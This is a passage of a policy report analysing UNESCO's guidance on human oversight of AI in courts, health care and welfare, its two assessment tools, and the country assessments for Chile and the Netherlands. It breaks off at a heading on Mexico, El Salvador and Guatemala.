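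ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* reports that the survey had over 500 respondents from 96 countries. That is about five per country, too few to describe any one national judiciary. The respondents included prosecutors as well as judges, so the 44% is not the share of judges who use AI to decide cases. The survey is also three years old, and use has probably grown since.

UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals*, dated 3 December 2025, contain 15 principles, according to Digital Watch. These include human oversight and auditability, meaning that someone can later check how a system worked. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes separate guidance for judicial institutions and for individual judges.

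The guidelines are meant to keep justice "human-led". Judges may use AI to work faster, but it should not replace their own judgment. This goes further than paragraph 63, which could be satisfied by having a person supervise a system that decides. Like the Recommendation, the guidelines don't bind any court, though most survey respondents had wanted mandatory rules.

UNESCO has also tried to fill the training gap with a free online course for judges on AI and the rule of law, offered with the University of Oxford. Turkey's higher education council announced the course in May 2026 (YÖK, 2026). The course may have limited effect, since 20 hours of training in the Pakistani trial did not stop doctors from following planted errors.

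### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. He found that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them. He also found that, by offering a safeguard that doesn't work, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial systems and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm.

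In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, even though the company kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the tool's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. It accepted an opaque tool partly because judges kept their discretion, without any test of whether they could tell when the scores were wrong.

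Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the proposal. The self-assessment in paragraph 57 covers suitability, but UNESCO never asks a hospital or court to show that its human reviewers catch errors. A ministry that quoted only paragraph 123(e) or 63 would be doing what Green criticizes.

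One reply is that people fail because institutions design their role badly. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had clinicians and an AI system assess cases independently, then had the AI compare the assessments and point out disagreements. The 70 clinicians reached 85% accuracy when the AI gave the first opinion and 82% when it gave the second, against 75% with conventional resources. Simple measures may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with 175 students, a warning that the AI could be wrong reduced the bias they picked up from it.

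Other improvements have had disappointing results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI advice. It also notes that the clinicians in the Everett trial did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Better design can enable people to oversee algorithms, contrary to Green's claim, but it does not always justify giving them the final decision.

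The most successful design may involve fewer human decisions. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with 105,934 women, which Sánchez reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every scan. It also cut the reading workload by 44%, without a rise in cancers that appeared between screenings. Rajpurkar proposes going further, with AI reading the cases where its confidence is high and doctors handling the rest. This would conflict with paragraph 123(e) if the AI's readings counted as diagnoses.

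Institutional oversight is a stronger reply, and Green himself favours it. Sánchez describes a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Staff had not detected the problem in routine use. A doctor who treats one patient at a time, like the welfare official with one file, is poorly placed to notice such a pattern. The monitoring in paragraph 62, which names both health care and the judiciary, is therefore more likely to expose a bad system than the doctor's final decision.

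The last reply is that an accountable decision-maker has value even if the decisions are no more accurate. This is convincing for courts. A defendant who faces years in prison can address a judge, who has to give reasons for a decision that a higher court can overturn. It matters to the defendant that the person listening could decide otherwise. But a judge who signs drafts without reading them provides none of this, and is only someone to blame when something goes wrong.

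The same argument is weaker for diagnosis. A patient with pneumonia mostly needs someone or something to recognise it, and the hospital can be liable for a mistake whether a person or a machine made it. But treatment often involves a choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one, which no accuracy score can settle. UNESCO would have done better to reserve final judgments in court for judges and choices of treatment for patients and their doctors, and to let the rule on diagnosis depend on the evidence.

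## What UNESCO's two assessment tools ask about human oversight

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. UNESCO has two tools that could produce such evidence, but neither does so reliably. The Readiness Assessment, which covers a whole country, has no question about human oversight. The Ethical Impact Assessment covers a single AI system and includes a full section on oversight, but the people who buy or sell the system fill it in, and a bad answer has no fixed consequence.

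UNESCO justifies the tools in a flyer about the Recommendation by arguing that nobody can regulate "every single aspect of AI without stifling innovation". Slides from the Asian Development Bank (ADB, 2024) describe the Readiness Assessment as a "macro diagnostic tool" and the Ethical Impact Assessment as a "micro-level procurement tool".

### How a Readiness Assessment works

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) contains the questionnaire and an outline of the process. UNESCO's staff started from the kinds of readiness listed in paragraph 49 of the Recommendation, such as legal, economic and cultural, and grouped them into five dimensions. A panel of more than 20 experts then refined the draft in five groups, one per dimension.

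| Dimension | Example of a qualitative question | Example of a quantitative indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory | Does the country have a national AI strategy? | Score on a cybersecurity index |
| Social and cultural | Is there a policy on AI's environmental impact? | Gender gap in internet use |
| Scientific and educational | Are there AI ethics courses for the general public? | AI patents per capita |
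| Economic | Is there a strategy for AI's effects on jobs? | Share of job vacancies that require AI skills |
| Technical and infrastructural | Does the country take part in setting AI standards? | Share of people with a mobile phone subscription |

The qualitative questions usually start with whether a law or policy exists, then cover what it contains and whether anyone has assessed how well it works. Many of the quantitative indicators come from public databases, so the team can fill them in without interviews.

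UNESCO first secures support from senior politicians and forms a national team, which ideally includes UNESCO staff, officials from several ministries, academics, and people from civil society and business. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with the team's support. UNESCO trains the team at a launch event, and a workshop halfway through may deal with missing data. A wider group comments on a draft of the country report at a final workshop.

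The finished report describes where the country stands on each dimension and includes a roadmap of institutions and rules to build or strengthen. UNESCO publishes the report in its online observatory on AI ethics and uses the findings to decide what training and other help to offer. A government can ask for a new assessment to measure its progress.

The assessments are carried out by different kinds of organisations. In India, the law firm Ikigai Law was the implementing partner, and the assessment drew on consultations with more than 600 people, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026). TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group, reports that Maricarmen Sequera led the research team there. In Ukraine, a consultancy launched the assessment jointly with UNESCO (PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*). A digital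 rights group may well think to ask who can overrule an algorithm when a business consultancy would not, so the wording of the questionnaire matters more in some countries than in others.

UNESCO says its aim is "not to rank countries against each other", although it wants countries to exchange information on particular topics. The questionnaire has no formula for combining the answers and no threshold at which a country counts as ready. Some of the indicators are themselves rankings, including a country's place in a data science table from Coursera, an online course company.

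By September 2024, 58 countries were carrying out the assessment, according to the ADB slides. UNESCO was still starting new assessments in May 2026 (AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO’s AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026)). It does not appear to have published a revised questionnaire by early December 2026, so the 2023 questions still matter.

### What the questionnaire leaves out

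None of the questions concerns human oversight of AI, the power to override a system, or life and death decisions. Five items come closest.

| Item | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3: Does the government inform people when AI profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services? | Whether people know that AI played a part | Whether a person made or checked the decision |
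| 2.2.1.1.9: Does the AI strategy require an impact assessment before deployment in certain domains? | Whether someone has to examine a system before use | Whether the assessment has to cover human oversight |
| 2.2.6.1.2: Are there situations in which people must learn that they are dealing with AI? | Openness about chatbots and similar systems | Whether people can ask for a human instead |
| 2.2.6.2: Does a law or policy provide for monitoring, redress and remedy when AI causes harm? | Help for victims afterwards | Whether anyone could have prevented the harm |
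| 2.2.6.2.2: Can regulators or courts request information about an AI system's inner workings? | Access to evidence | Whether they can suspend the system or reverse its decisions |

A sixth item is about whether officials need special approval before buying AI. It is somewhat relevant to paragraph 36, under which ceding control has to be a human decision, but approving a purchase is different from deciding what the system may do without a person. The only hint of a way to stop a system is in a footnote to the question about technical standards, which lists a standard on "fail-safe design" among about a dozen others.

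The questions also leave out the Recommendation's specific rules on human decisions. In the health questions, UNESCO asks whether a country's digital health policy mentions AI, covers mental health and considers children. It doesn't ask whether a human makes the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, which paragraph 123(e) requires. The questions on due process cover the main law protecting it, but not whether judges use AI or who supervises them when they do. UNESCO also doesn't ask about legal personality for AI.

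UNESCO's questions cover public oversight better than oversight by individuals. UNESCO asks whether a country has a data protection authority, which is one of the monitoring bodies listed in paragraph 62 of the Recommendation, and what its mandate is. A careful researcher could use this question and the one on regulators' access to information to describe how a country supervises AI. But the answers would not show whether the authority had ever examined an AI system.

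By contrast, UNESCO asks how many Kaggle grandmasters a country has per capita. Kaggle is a website that runs data science competitions, and grandmaster is its highest rank. UNESCO also asks for the distance in kilometres to the nearest data centre and the share of the population with electricity. These figures are easy to look up, while no database records how well people oversee AI. But a researcher can still read a country's laws to find out whether they require a person to review automated decisions, as UNESCO already expects for data protection in the questionnaire.

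The structure of the questionnaire explains part of the gap. UNESCO built it from the dimensions in paragraph 49, not from the ten principles, so no principle was guaranteed coverage. The questionnaire still covers several of them. Data protection has 11 follow-up questions about the law alone, and there are sections on sustainability, diversity and public education about AI. UNESCO could have included human oversight in the legal dimension as easily as it did data protection.

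A government could therefore do well on every legal question while letting software stop people's benefits with no human check. It would need to tell claimants that it used AI, assess the system's impact first, offer compensation for harm and answer regulators' questions. These measures are useful, but the country report could still omit that no official could continue a family's payments during an appeal.

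### What the Ethical Impact Assessment asks

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI systems, though companies can use it too. The first part covers the purpose of the project, whether AI is a proportionate way to achieve it, who is in charge and which affected groups the team will consult. The second part goes through the Recommendation's principles. For each one, the team answers questions about the project's safeguards and then lists the good and bad effects it expects.

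The section on human oversight and determination has seven main questions, here in simpler words:

1. Does the model change as it interacts with data in use?
2. Does the system replace people, replace another computer system, or add something new?
3. If it takes over people's work, how did the team preserve their knowledge, and how far did those people help to develop the system?
4. Does the system have the authority to make decisions that affect people? If so, is there "meaningful human oversight" before a decision takes effect?
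5. Is it always possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, and who on the team bears it?
6. Can a human override the system's decisions, who has the authority to do so, and what biases might that person bring?
7. Is there a risk that people will rely on the system so much that they lose autonomy?

The fourth question goes further than the Recommendation because it applies to any decision that affects people, including the small loans that paragraph 36 would let a bank automate. The assessment would not forbid a bank from making these loans without a human seeing them, but the bank would have to say so in its written answer.

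Some of the most useful questions about oversight are in other sections. In the section on accountability, UNESCO asks whether the system can make decisions that the people in charge lack the competence to criticise or override. It asks who can review complaints and correct a decision, and how long the review and the correction will take. Paragraph 38 of the Recommendation describes such a reviewer but sets no deadline, so the tool fills a gap. UNESCO also asks whether anyone monitors the staff who can override the system.

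The question on life and death is weaker. The tool quotes paragraph 26, including its rule on "final human determination", and then asks whether the system's effects could be irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death, with prison sentences and medical treatment as examples. The neighbouring questions on social scoring and mass surveillance also ask about safeguards, but this one has no follow-up, so a team can answer "yes" without stating who makes the final decision. The fourth oversight question, some twenty pages later, may reveal the omission, but only if the team accepts that the system makes decisions.

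UNESCO knew that oversight can fail, since it warns in the introduction to the oversight section that oversight has to be "meaningful and effective" and cites a 2019 study by Green and Chen on how people use algorithmic risk scores. However, the questions that follow ask teams to describe their oversight, not to show that it works. A team can describe its override procedure in full without having tested whether staff notice errors.

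### Who fills it in

UNESCO lets the buyer decide how to divide the work but gives two examples. In the first, the buyer owns no data and doesn't yet know what the system will look like. In the second, the buyer has its own images and has already consulted the people affected. In both, the questions on human oversight are among those the buyer can send to companies bidding for the contract or leave until later.

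A bidder is a poor source for many of these answers, partly because it wants to win the contract. It knows whether the software has an override button, but not how many officials the ministry will employ, how much time each will have per file, or whether managers will discourage staff from disagreeing with the system. UNESCO advises buyers and suppliers to discuss the answers openly, and a good buyer would fill in the staffing details itself. The format would be better if it separated questions about the software from questions about the office that will use it.

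### The welfare fraud system

The ministry with the fraud detection system could fill in the assessment honestly and still learn little about whether its officials catch wrong flags.

| Question | What the ministry could answer | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Can users opt out of the output, challenge it or reverse it? | Yes, an official can reject any flag | Whether the claimant can, since the claimant never uses the system |
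| Are the effects irreversible or hard to reverse? | No, the ministry can restore payments | Whether claimants lose their homes in the meantime |
| Does the system have authority to make decisions? | No, an official confirms each flag | Whether officials ever disagree with it |
| Can a human override it? | Yes, every official on the team | How often they do so |
| Is there a risk of over-reliance? | Some, but the ministry trains its staff | Whether the training works |
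| Do those in charge lack the competence to criticise any decision? | No, they are experienced | How they could criticise a score that comes without reasons |
| Who can correct a decision after a complaint? | The benefits office, within 30 days | Whether the reviewer is the official who confirmed the flag |

The ministry's answer about authority weakens the assessment most. UNESCO asks about meaningful oversight only if the system has the authority to decide. Because an official formally makes the decision, the ministry can answer "no" and skip the question, even though automation bias matters most in this arrangement. A system that stopped payments by itself would therefore get more scrutiny on oversight than one whose advice officials approved without reading.

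Even if the ministry answered, it could call a very brief check "meaningful". At half an hour each, the 5,850 flags in the earlier example would take 2,925 hours to check, or a year's work for nearly two full-time officials. At five minutes each, they would take about 490 hours. The ministry could give the same written answer in both cases, because UNESCO doesn't ask about time or staff numbers.

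The share of flags that officials reject would be more informative than most of these answers. Because about 85% of the flags are wrong, officials who checked them well would reject about 85%. If they rejected only 5%, the ministry would know that its oversight had failed. It could measure this share before launch by giving officials old claims whose outcomes it already knows, with the system's flags attached. UNESCO asks whether there is a record of all the system's decisions, so the data might exist after launch, but it doesn't ask how often people overrule those decisions.

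After answering the questions, the team has to rate each harm it expects. Suppose it lists "officials confirm wrong flags". The harm is "serious" if it temporarily degrades someone's dignity or autonomy, and "critical" if the damage is significant and lasting. It would be serious for a claimant who gets the money back in three weeks and critical for one who loses a home. The team would rate how easily the ministry can repair the harm as "medium" for the first claimant and "low" for the second. It should rate the likelihood as "very high" for both, given how many flags are wrong.

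The severity rating thus depends on which claimant the team has in mind. UNESCO admits that severity is relative and depends partly on "the arbitrary judgement of project teams". To address this, the tool requires teams to consult people the system may affect when rating its effects. Claimants would probably insist on the higher rating. But UNESCO lets teams adjust the amount of consultation to the project's size and urgency, and a ministry under pressure to cut fraud can easily call its project urgent.

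### What follows from a bad answer

The Ethical Impact Assessment has no pass mark, and no combination of ratings blocks a purchase. Nobody outside the project has to approve the answers. The first part comes closest to a barrier. Before continuing, the team should establish that the Recommendation does not prohibit the project and that using AI is proportionate, but it makes that judgement itself.

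UNESCO suggests that a buyer can use the answers to change the design, write requirements into the contract, or choose between bidders. Writing requirements into the contract is probably the most effective option, because it is the only one that creates a legal duty. The ministry could require the supplier to give reasons with every score and to record every rejected flag. A supplier that failed to do so would be in breach of contract, even though the Recommendation is voluntary.

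The tool also asks the team to describe "extreme cases that would warrant immediate stopping of the AI system". This partly makes up for the Recommendation having no explicit provision on off switches. The welfare ministry could commit itself to halting the system if more than half of a month's flags turned out to be wrong. On the figures above, it would have to do so in the first month. But UNESCO doesn't ask who would stop the system or how quickly they could do it.

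UNESCO encourages governments to publish completed assessments but does not require it, so a ministry could conclude in private that its officials were likely to approve flags automatically and then buy the system anyway. Publication could put some pressure on such a ministry. Green's proposal is stricter, because the public could reject the plan before the agency went ahead.

### Where governments have used it

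The best documented uses are pilots in Latin America that UNESCO ran with GobLab UAI, a public innovation laboratory at a Chilean university. Apolitical's *Piloting UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment for public sector AI* describes them and gives 2024 as the launch year. Bogotá's city government assessed Chatico, a chatbot that answers residents' questions about city services. In Peru, five public bodies used the tool on systems in agriculture, energy regulation, environmental certification and education. Excelsis, a private company in Paraguay, tried the tool on a chatbot for its own data.

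A team typically needed one or two sessions of about half a day. Participants said the assessment led to conversations about responsible AI that their organisations had not had before, and several called the experience transformative. In Bogotá, it raised questions about how the city managed residents' data and whether it governed the chatbot adequately. In Paraguay, it exposed gaps between the assessment and the country's existing rules.

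These results suggest that the tool is practical, but they provide little evidence on whether it improves human oversight. Apolitical reports no finding on oversight from any of the pilots and notes that the published record doesn't show what the institutions changed afterwards. Its account is also second-hand and was written with help from AI. Chatbots that answer questions are an easy test because they seldom decide anything about a person. A pilot on a system that refuses benefits or ranks patients would be more revealing.

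The participants wanted plainer language, an interactive online version, and modules that would let a team concentrate on the principles most relevant to its system. According to Apolitical, UNESCO is already using these suggestions to revise the tool. Modules would save time, but a ministry that believed its system only gave advice might skip the one on human oversight entirely, just as it can now skip the question on meaningful oversight.

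Australia's government has been more open than UNESCO about testing a similar tool. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) tried a draft AI impact assessment in 21 agencies in late 2024, published a report on the results, and is using them to update the tool. UNESCO could publish a similar report on its pilots, ideally with the completed assessments attached.

Other organisations have built separate tools, so the Recommendation can have influence beyond UNESCO's own form. *Responsible AI Assessments* (2024) describes a method that GIZ, Germany's development agency, created with the auditing firm Eticas and experts from Africa and the Asia-Pacific region. The method builds on the Recommendation, and GIZ tested it on seven AI activities in six countries, according to IRCAI (2025), an AI research centre. For health care, the *AI-GUARD Tool* (2026), which the Pan American Health Organization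 (PAHO) developed with the Inter-American Development Bank, explicitly covers human oversight mechanisms before a system goes into use. In September 2026, a UNESCO-supported network of civil society groups and universities added a tool on openness in government AI (Global CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy's *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool* (2026)).

Nobody seems to have counted how many governments use the Ethical Impact Assessment. In the *Regional IA Roadmap* (2024), Latin American and Caribbean governments planned annual reports on how the region is applying both of UNESCO's tools, which could fill part of this gap. A useful report would include how many systems were assessed and how many purchases governments changed or cancelled as a result.

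### Whether countries should face the question too

One defence of the Readiness Assessment is that human oversight should be assessed for each individual system. Whether an official can overrule a fraud score depends on the software, the workload and the manager, none of which a national questionnaire can capture. A question about national law might do harm, since a government could get credit in its country report for the kind of unworkable oversight policy that Green criticises. UNESCO also designed the two tools to work together. At the final workshop of the Readiness Assessment, the national team discusses adopting the Ethical Impact Assessment.

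The principle applies to more than systems, which weakens this defence. Paragraph 35 is addressed to states, which also write liability rules, regulate medical AI and decide what powers regulators have. A researcher can check all of this without examining any software. The questionnaire also covers data protection law at length, even though privacy depends on the details of each system just as much as oversight does.

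The second tool is also a weak backup for the first. A government may decline to adopt it, and even if the government does adopt it, a ministry may not use it for a particular purchase. The Readiness Assessment's question about impact assessments does not solve this, because a government can answer "yes" even if its assessment covers only privacy. If nobody asks about oversight at the national level, the country can complete the whole process without learning that its ministries never assess oversight.

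UNESCO doesn't certify countries as ready, so the omission mainly weakens the roadmap. UNESCO bases its recommendations and offers of help on the findings, so it is less likely to provide either for a problem that no question covers. A country could receive advice on training more data scientists but none on giving claimants a reviewer with the power to restore their payments.

A few additional questions in the legal dimension would fix most of this:

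- Which decisions may public bodies leave to AI without a person checking each one, and who authorises this?
- Can someone who challenges an automated decision reach an official with the power to change it, and within what time?
- Which authority can suspend an AI system that a ministry is using?
- Do health laws and court rules reserve any final decisions for people?
- How often do human reviewers overturn the output of the AI systems that the government uses most?

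The last question guards against Green's objection, because a government with a good policy and no overturned decisions would need to explain why there were none. Many governments would have no figures, but that would also be worth reporting in a country report. National teams could start asking these questions before a new edition comes out, since UNESCO tells them they "should not feel constrained" by the printed ones and encourages them to add details it did not request.

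## Country assessments in Latin America, the Caribbean and Europe

The questionnaire behind Chile's country report has no question on human oversight. The report uses the phrase, but only in two lists of principles, and none of its 20 recommendations specifies which decisions a person should make. People in the Netherlands have stronger protection against automated decisions, mostly because of EU law and reforms that followed Dutch welfare scandals. The law and the reforms both predate the country's Readiness Assessment.

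Chile was the first country to complete the assessment, in 2023. Mexico's report followed in 2024, the Netherlands' in 2025, and Guatemala's and El Salvador's in 2026. Chile's report was the first product of a project that UNESCO runs with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation in Chile, Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. Fourteen Latin American countries have taken up the assessment, according to Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial's *RAM Methodology*.

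### Two mentions in Chile's report

Foresight Consultancy drafted UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) with help from Chile's science ministry. More than 200 people attended workshops in six regions, and over 100 experts joined online.

| Question | Answer in Chile's report | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name human oversight or determination? | Yes, as "human oversight and decision-making", in two lists of principles and without a definition | 43, 46 |
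| Which existing laws does it credit? | Due process, administrative procedure, access to government information and a 1999 data protection law, but no right to human review of automated decisions | 16, 18–19 |
| Does it mention life and death decisions? | No. It covers digital health policy and a workshop on health and security, but has no rule on who decides | 24–25, 39 |
| What does it recommend on oversight? | A specialised body to monitor AI, "clear oversight and accountability mechanisms" in a future law, and ethical principles in government guidelines and purchasing rules | 43–46 |

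The consultants probably wrote "decision-making" because the Spanish version of the Recommendation uses the word for "decision" where the English version uses "determination". Their phrase is a little clearer than UNESCO's, but they didn't explain what it would require.

The mention on page 43 matters more because it concerns legislation. The consultants suggested that Chile consider several principles for a future AI law, including human oversight, and then set out seven elements the law should contain. None of the seven is devoted to human decision-making, although transparency and non-discrimination each have one. The closest is the element on oversight and accountability mechanisms, which a regulator could satisfy by auditing AI systems once a year, without anyone checking individual decisions.

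Another element would prohibit unacceptable uses of AI, such as mass surveillance "without proper consent". This is weaker than paragraph 26 of the Recommendation, under which nobody should use AI for mass surveillance at all.

The consultants proposed (p. 46) that the president issue guidelines on ethical principles for government agencies in the first half of 2024, but they left the content open. Guidelines are quicker to write than laws, and the president could have used these to tell every agency to name an official with the power to overrule its AI systems.

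They gave more detail on public oversight. The specialised body would monitor whether AI systems comply with the law and propose better rules, and an independent body would issue guidance and audit assessments. They didn't specify whether either body could suspend a system.

Purchasing rules were another way to put the principle into practice. In December 2022, Chile's public purchasing agency had published standard bidding terms for AI projects, developed with Adolfo Ibáñez University, which later became UNESCO's partner in piloting the Ethical Impact Assessment. The consultants recommended writing the Recommendation's principles into such terms, which would have allowed a buyer to make a working override a condition of the contract. They listed this among ten high-priority measures on page 42 but gave it medium priority on page 52, so it is unclear how urgent they thought it was.

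### A benefit claimant in Chile in 2023

According to UNESCO, if the ministry with the fraud detection system had been in Chile when the consultants did their work, it would have had no duty to tell the claimant that AI was involved and would have needed no special approval to buy the system. She could have asked about it under the law on access to government information, but she would first have had to suspect that an algorithm was used.

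The 1999 data protection law let the claimant ask to have her data deleted and seek compensation for some kinds of harm. But the consultants considered the law out of date because it put too few limits on public bodies, its penalties were too low, and no single authority enforced it. Chile also had no law on oversight, compensation or recourse for damage caused by AI. To get her payments back, she would have had to rely on ordinary administrative procedure, which was not designed for unexplained scores.

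The executive summary leaves out most of this. It describes Chile's legal and policy instruments as "robust" and names data protection and data sharing as the main areas for improvement. The report mentions the lack of rules on recourse on page 20 and, in half a sentence, in the foreword.

Many workshop participants wanted people to be able to understand and appeal decisions made with algorithms. But at the session on AI in government, they also saw an opportunity in giving officials less discretion over social benefits, because this could improve how the state distributes money and reduce corruption. This is a serious argument against human determination, because an official with the final decision can take bribes or favour relatives as well as make careless mistakes. UNESCO's principle does not address this argument.

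The corruption argument supports limiting officials' discretion more than removing officials from the decision. A ministry could let officials overrule a score only if they record their reasons, and have someone outside the office check a sample. This would make favours harder to hide, and honest claimants could still make their case to a person. The consultants reported both views but did not try to reconcile them.

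### Health and security in the Chilean workshops

Thirty-two people met in the Bío Bío region to discuss AI in health, education and security. They hoped that AI would support doctors, predict illness earlier and shorten waiting lists in public hospitals. They worried that it would replace people, that patients might not know whether they were talking to a person, and that AI would work poorly in mental health care.

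If software decides which patients see a heart specialist first, some of those who wait may die, so under paragraph 26 a person should make the final decision about the order. The consultants do not discuss who would approve the order in their account of the workshop, and their 20 recommendations include no rule on diagnosis or treatment.

Security received even less attention. Participants in the Bío Bío session identified no specific opportunities for it, though people at another workshop wanted rules for AI in sensitive areas such as security. The report makes no recommendation on police weapons or military AI. Chile's national AI policy covers cyber defence, so security was partly within the assessment's scope.

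### What UNESCO can take credit for in Chile

On 2 May 2024, Chile's government presented a revised national AI policy, an action plan and an AI bill. UNESCO (2024) announced that these followed the recommendations of its assessment. That is partly true of the policy and less clear for the bill. It does not apply to the reform that strengthened human review the most.

The government was already revising its 2021 policy when the consultants recommended a revision, so their finished report can't have caused it. A committee of ministries had met for this purpose on 4 August 2023, and the government planned to publish the new version by the end of that year. UNESCO still influenced the revision before there was a report, through the Recommendation and the joint work on the assessment. The changes concerned only the part on ethics and regulation and were meant to bring it into line with the Recommendation.

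*The AI bill.* Members of Congress had introduced a bill in April 2023, before the workshops began. The consultants advised the government to discuss the need for a specific AI bill with Congress and the public, and to study the rules of the EU, the United States and China first. The government introduced its own bill within a year, so the assessment may have sped it up. As introduced, the government's bill listed human intervention and supervision among its principles. The definition of this principle did not come from the assessment and closely follows the one the European Parliament had adopted for the AI Act in June 2023.

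Chile's new data protection law, Law 21,719, was published in December 2024 and is due to take effect on 1 December 2026. It gives people the right to object to automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions, and provides for human intervention. It also creates a single data protection authority, which Chile lacked in 2023.

The consultants had asked for urgency on this law because the old one was outdated and Chile had made international commitments to replace it. They did not mention a right to human review. The bill dated from 2017, before states asked UNESCO to draft the Recommendation. It was in its final stages in Congress at the time of the assessment, so UNESCO added at most a little pressure near the end.

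Chile's policy survived a change of government in 2022, which the consultants attributed partly to wide participation in drafting it. They also warned that the four-year presidential term makes long-term policy difficult. Statutory rights are less vulnerable to a change of president than policy principles, because a new president can rewrite a policy without Congress.

### Dutch safeguards before the assessment

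In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. A year earlier, a court in The Hague had stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that linked government databases to look for welfare fraud. The government responded to such cases by setting up a public register of its algorithms and a department to coordinate their supervision.

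| Safeguard | Start | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Right to human intervention in some automated decisions | 2018 | EU data protection law |
| Algorithm supervisor within the data protection authority | January 2023 | Response to Dutch scandals |
| Algorithm register | In use by 2023 | Response to Dutch scandals, later also the EU's AI Act |
| Government vision on generative AI | 2024 | Dutch policy |
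| Human oversight duties for high-risk AI | Act in force since 2024, with duties phased in | EU's AI Act |

The Dutch assessment came out in May 2025. TNO, a research institute, carried it out for the education and interior ministries. It collected data on about a hundred indicators and held two workshops with experts in 2024. TNO Vector's *The Netherlands scores well on UNESCO recommendation for ethical use of AI* (2025) credits the country with robust legislation and transparency, close alignment with EU rules, and a central algorithm register that strengthens public trust. It adds that these strengths do not mean the country is ready, and that AI governance needs continuous attention.

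TNO's summary does not mention human oversight, though a summary that short could easily omit something in the full report. Its examples of the Recommendation's principles are accountability, transparency and privacy, the same three Gabriela Ramos had used in her foreword to Chile's report. Officials who know the Recommendation only through such introductions may not realise that it has a principle on human oversight.

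The 2024 vision on generative AI comes closer to the principle. *Van praktijk naar beleid* (2025), Boekman's article on AI and culture policy, lists the vision's four starting points, including that generative AI should serve human welfare and safeguard human autonomy. Autonomy is broader than human determination, and a ministry could respect it in general while letting software decide particular cases.

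### The Dutch algorithm register

The register is relevant to human oversight because its standard form includes a question about how people can check and adjust an algorithm's results. A claimant, a journalist or a member of parliament could use the answer to find out whether anyone reviews a fraud flag, but only if ministries register their systems.

Seven months before TNO praised the register, the Netherlands Court of Audit had found that it listed only 5% of the AI systems reported by 70 government organisations, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The organisations reported 433 systems that they used or had used, so about 22 were in the register. Of the 433, 167 were still experimental. The police had the most systems, with 23, followed by the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, with 10, and both work in areas where a wrong decision can do the most harm.

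Organisations did not have to register every system, so a low figure does not necessarily mean they broke the rules. But Dutch senators, in questions to the government published by the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, described the 5% as a share of high-risk systems only. If they were right, the result was worse, because ministries were failing to register the systems that most needed it. The two accounts conflict, but under either one a citizen who searched the register would have found few of the AI systems in use.

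EU law was already prompting the registration of algorithms. In its *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), the Dutch Data Protection Authority expected the government to identify its algorithms and their risks by the first half of 2024, to determine which would count as high-risk under the AI Act. The high-risk algorithms would then have to go into the register.

In a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house, the government reported that agencies had become more aware of how to use algorithms responsibly. It gave several reasons, including attention to the register, a national framework for algorithms, a human rights impact assessment and the AI Act. UNESCO's assessment was not among them. The assessment was still new, so its absence doesn't prove that it had no effect, but the government evidently had enough other reasons to act.

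### Challenging a decision in the Netherlands

EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. Where such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand that a human intervene. The law is binding, unlike paragraph 38 of the Recommendation, but it is also narrower. The ministry in the welfare case could argue that the right does not apply, because an official confirms every flag.

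Verboeket and Van den Brink (2026), in *Netherlands*, explain that an authority's choice to use an algorithm or AI system is not a "decision" under Dutch administrative law. A claimant can therefore ask an administrative court to overturn a decision to stop a payment, but has to go to a civil court to challenge the system behind it, as the opponents of SyRI successfully did.

This division fits badly with paragraph 36 of the Recommendation, which treats ceding control as a deliberate human decision. Dutch administrative courts cannot review that decision directly. Claimants could each win back their payments while the system kept wrongly flagging other people. A civil case can stop such a system, as the SyRI case did, but a single benefit claimant is unlikely to bring one without support from a campaign group.

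Supervisors could act without waiting for a lawsuit. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies living and working conditions, reports that the new algorithm supervisor began work inside the data protection authority on 1 January 2023. Subjects covered in its first reports included discrimination in law enforcement and wrongly flagged financial transactions. This is the kind of public oversight that paragraph 62 describes.

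It is less clear what supervisors should look for. In a Computer Weekly article, an expert named Wiggers says data management and cybersecurity are fairly easy to monitor, but asks what the "human oversight" required by European law means and how far it goes. UNESCO's Recommendation leaves the same question open.

Separately from the Dutch assessment, UNESCO agreed to work with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure on a report of best practices and on training for officials, according to Verdict. The project is part of a wider effort to help EU countries apply the AI Act. If the training covers how to test whether a human overseer notices errors, UNESCO could do more for human oversight by helping to enforce the Act than by assessing countries against its own Recommendation.

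### Mexico, El Salvador and Guatemala

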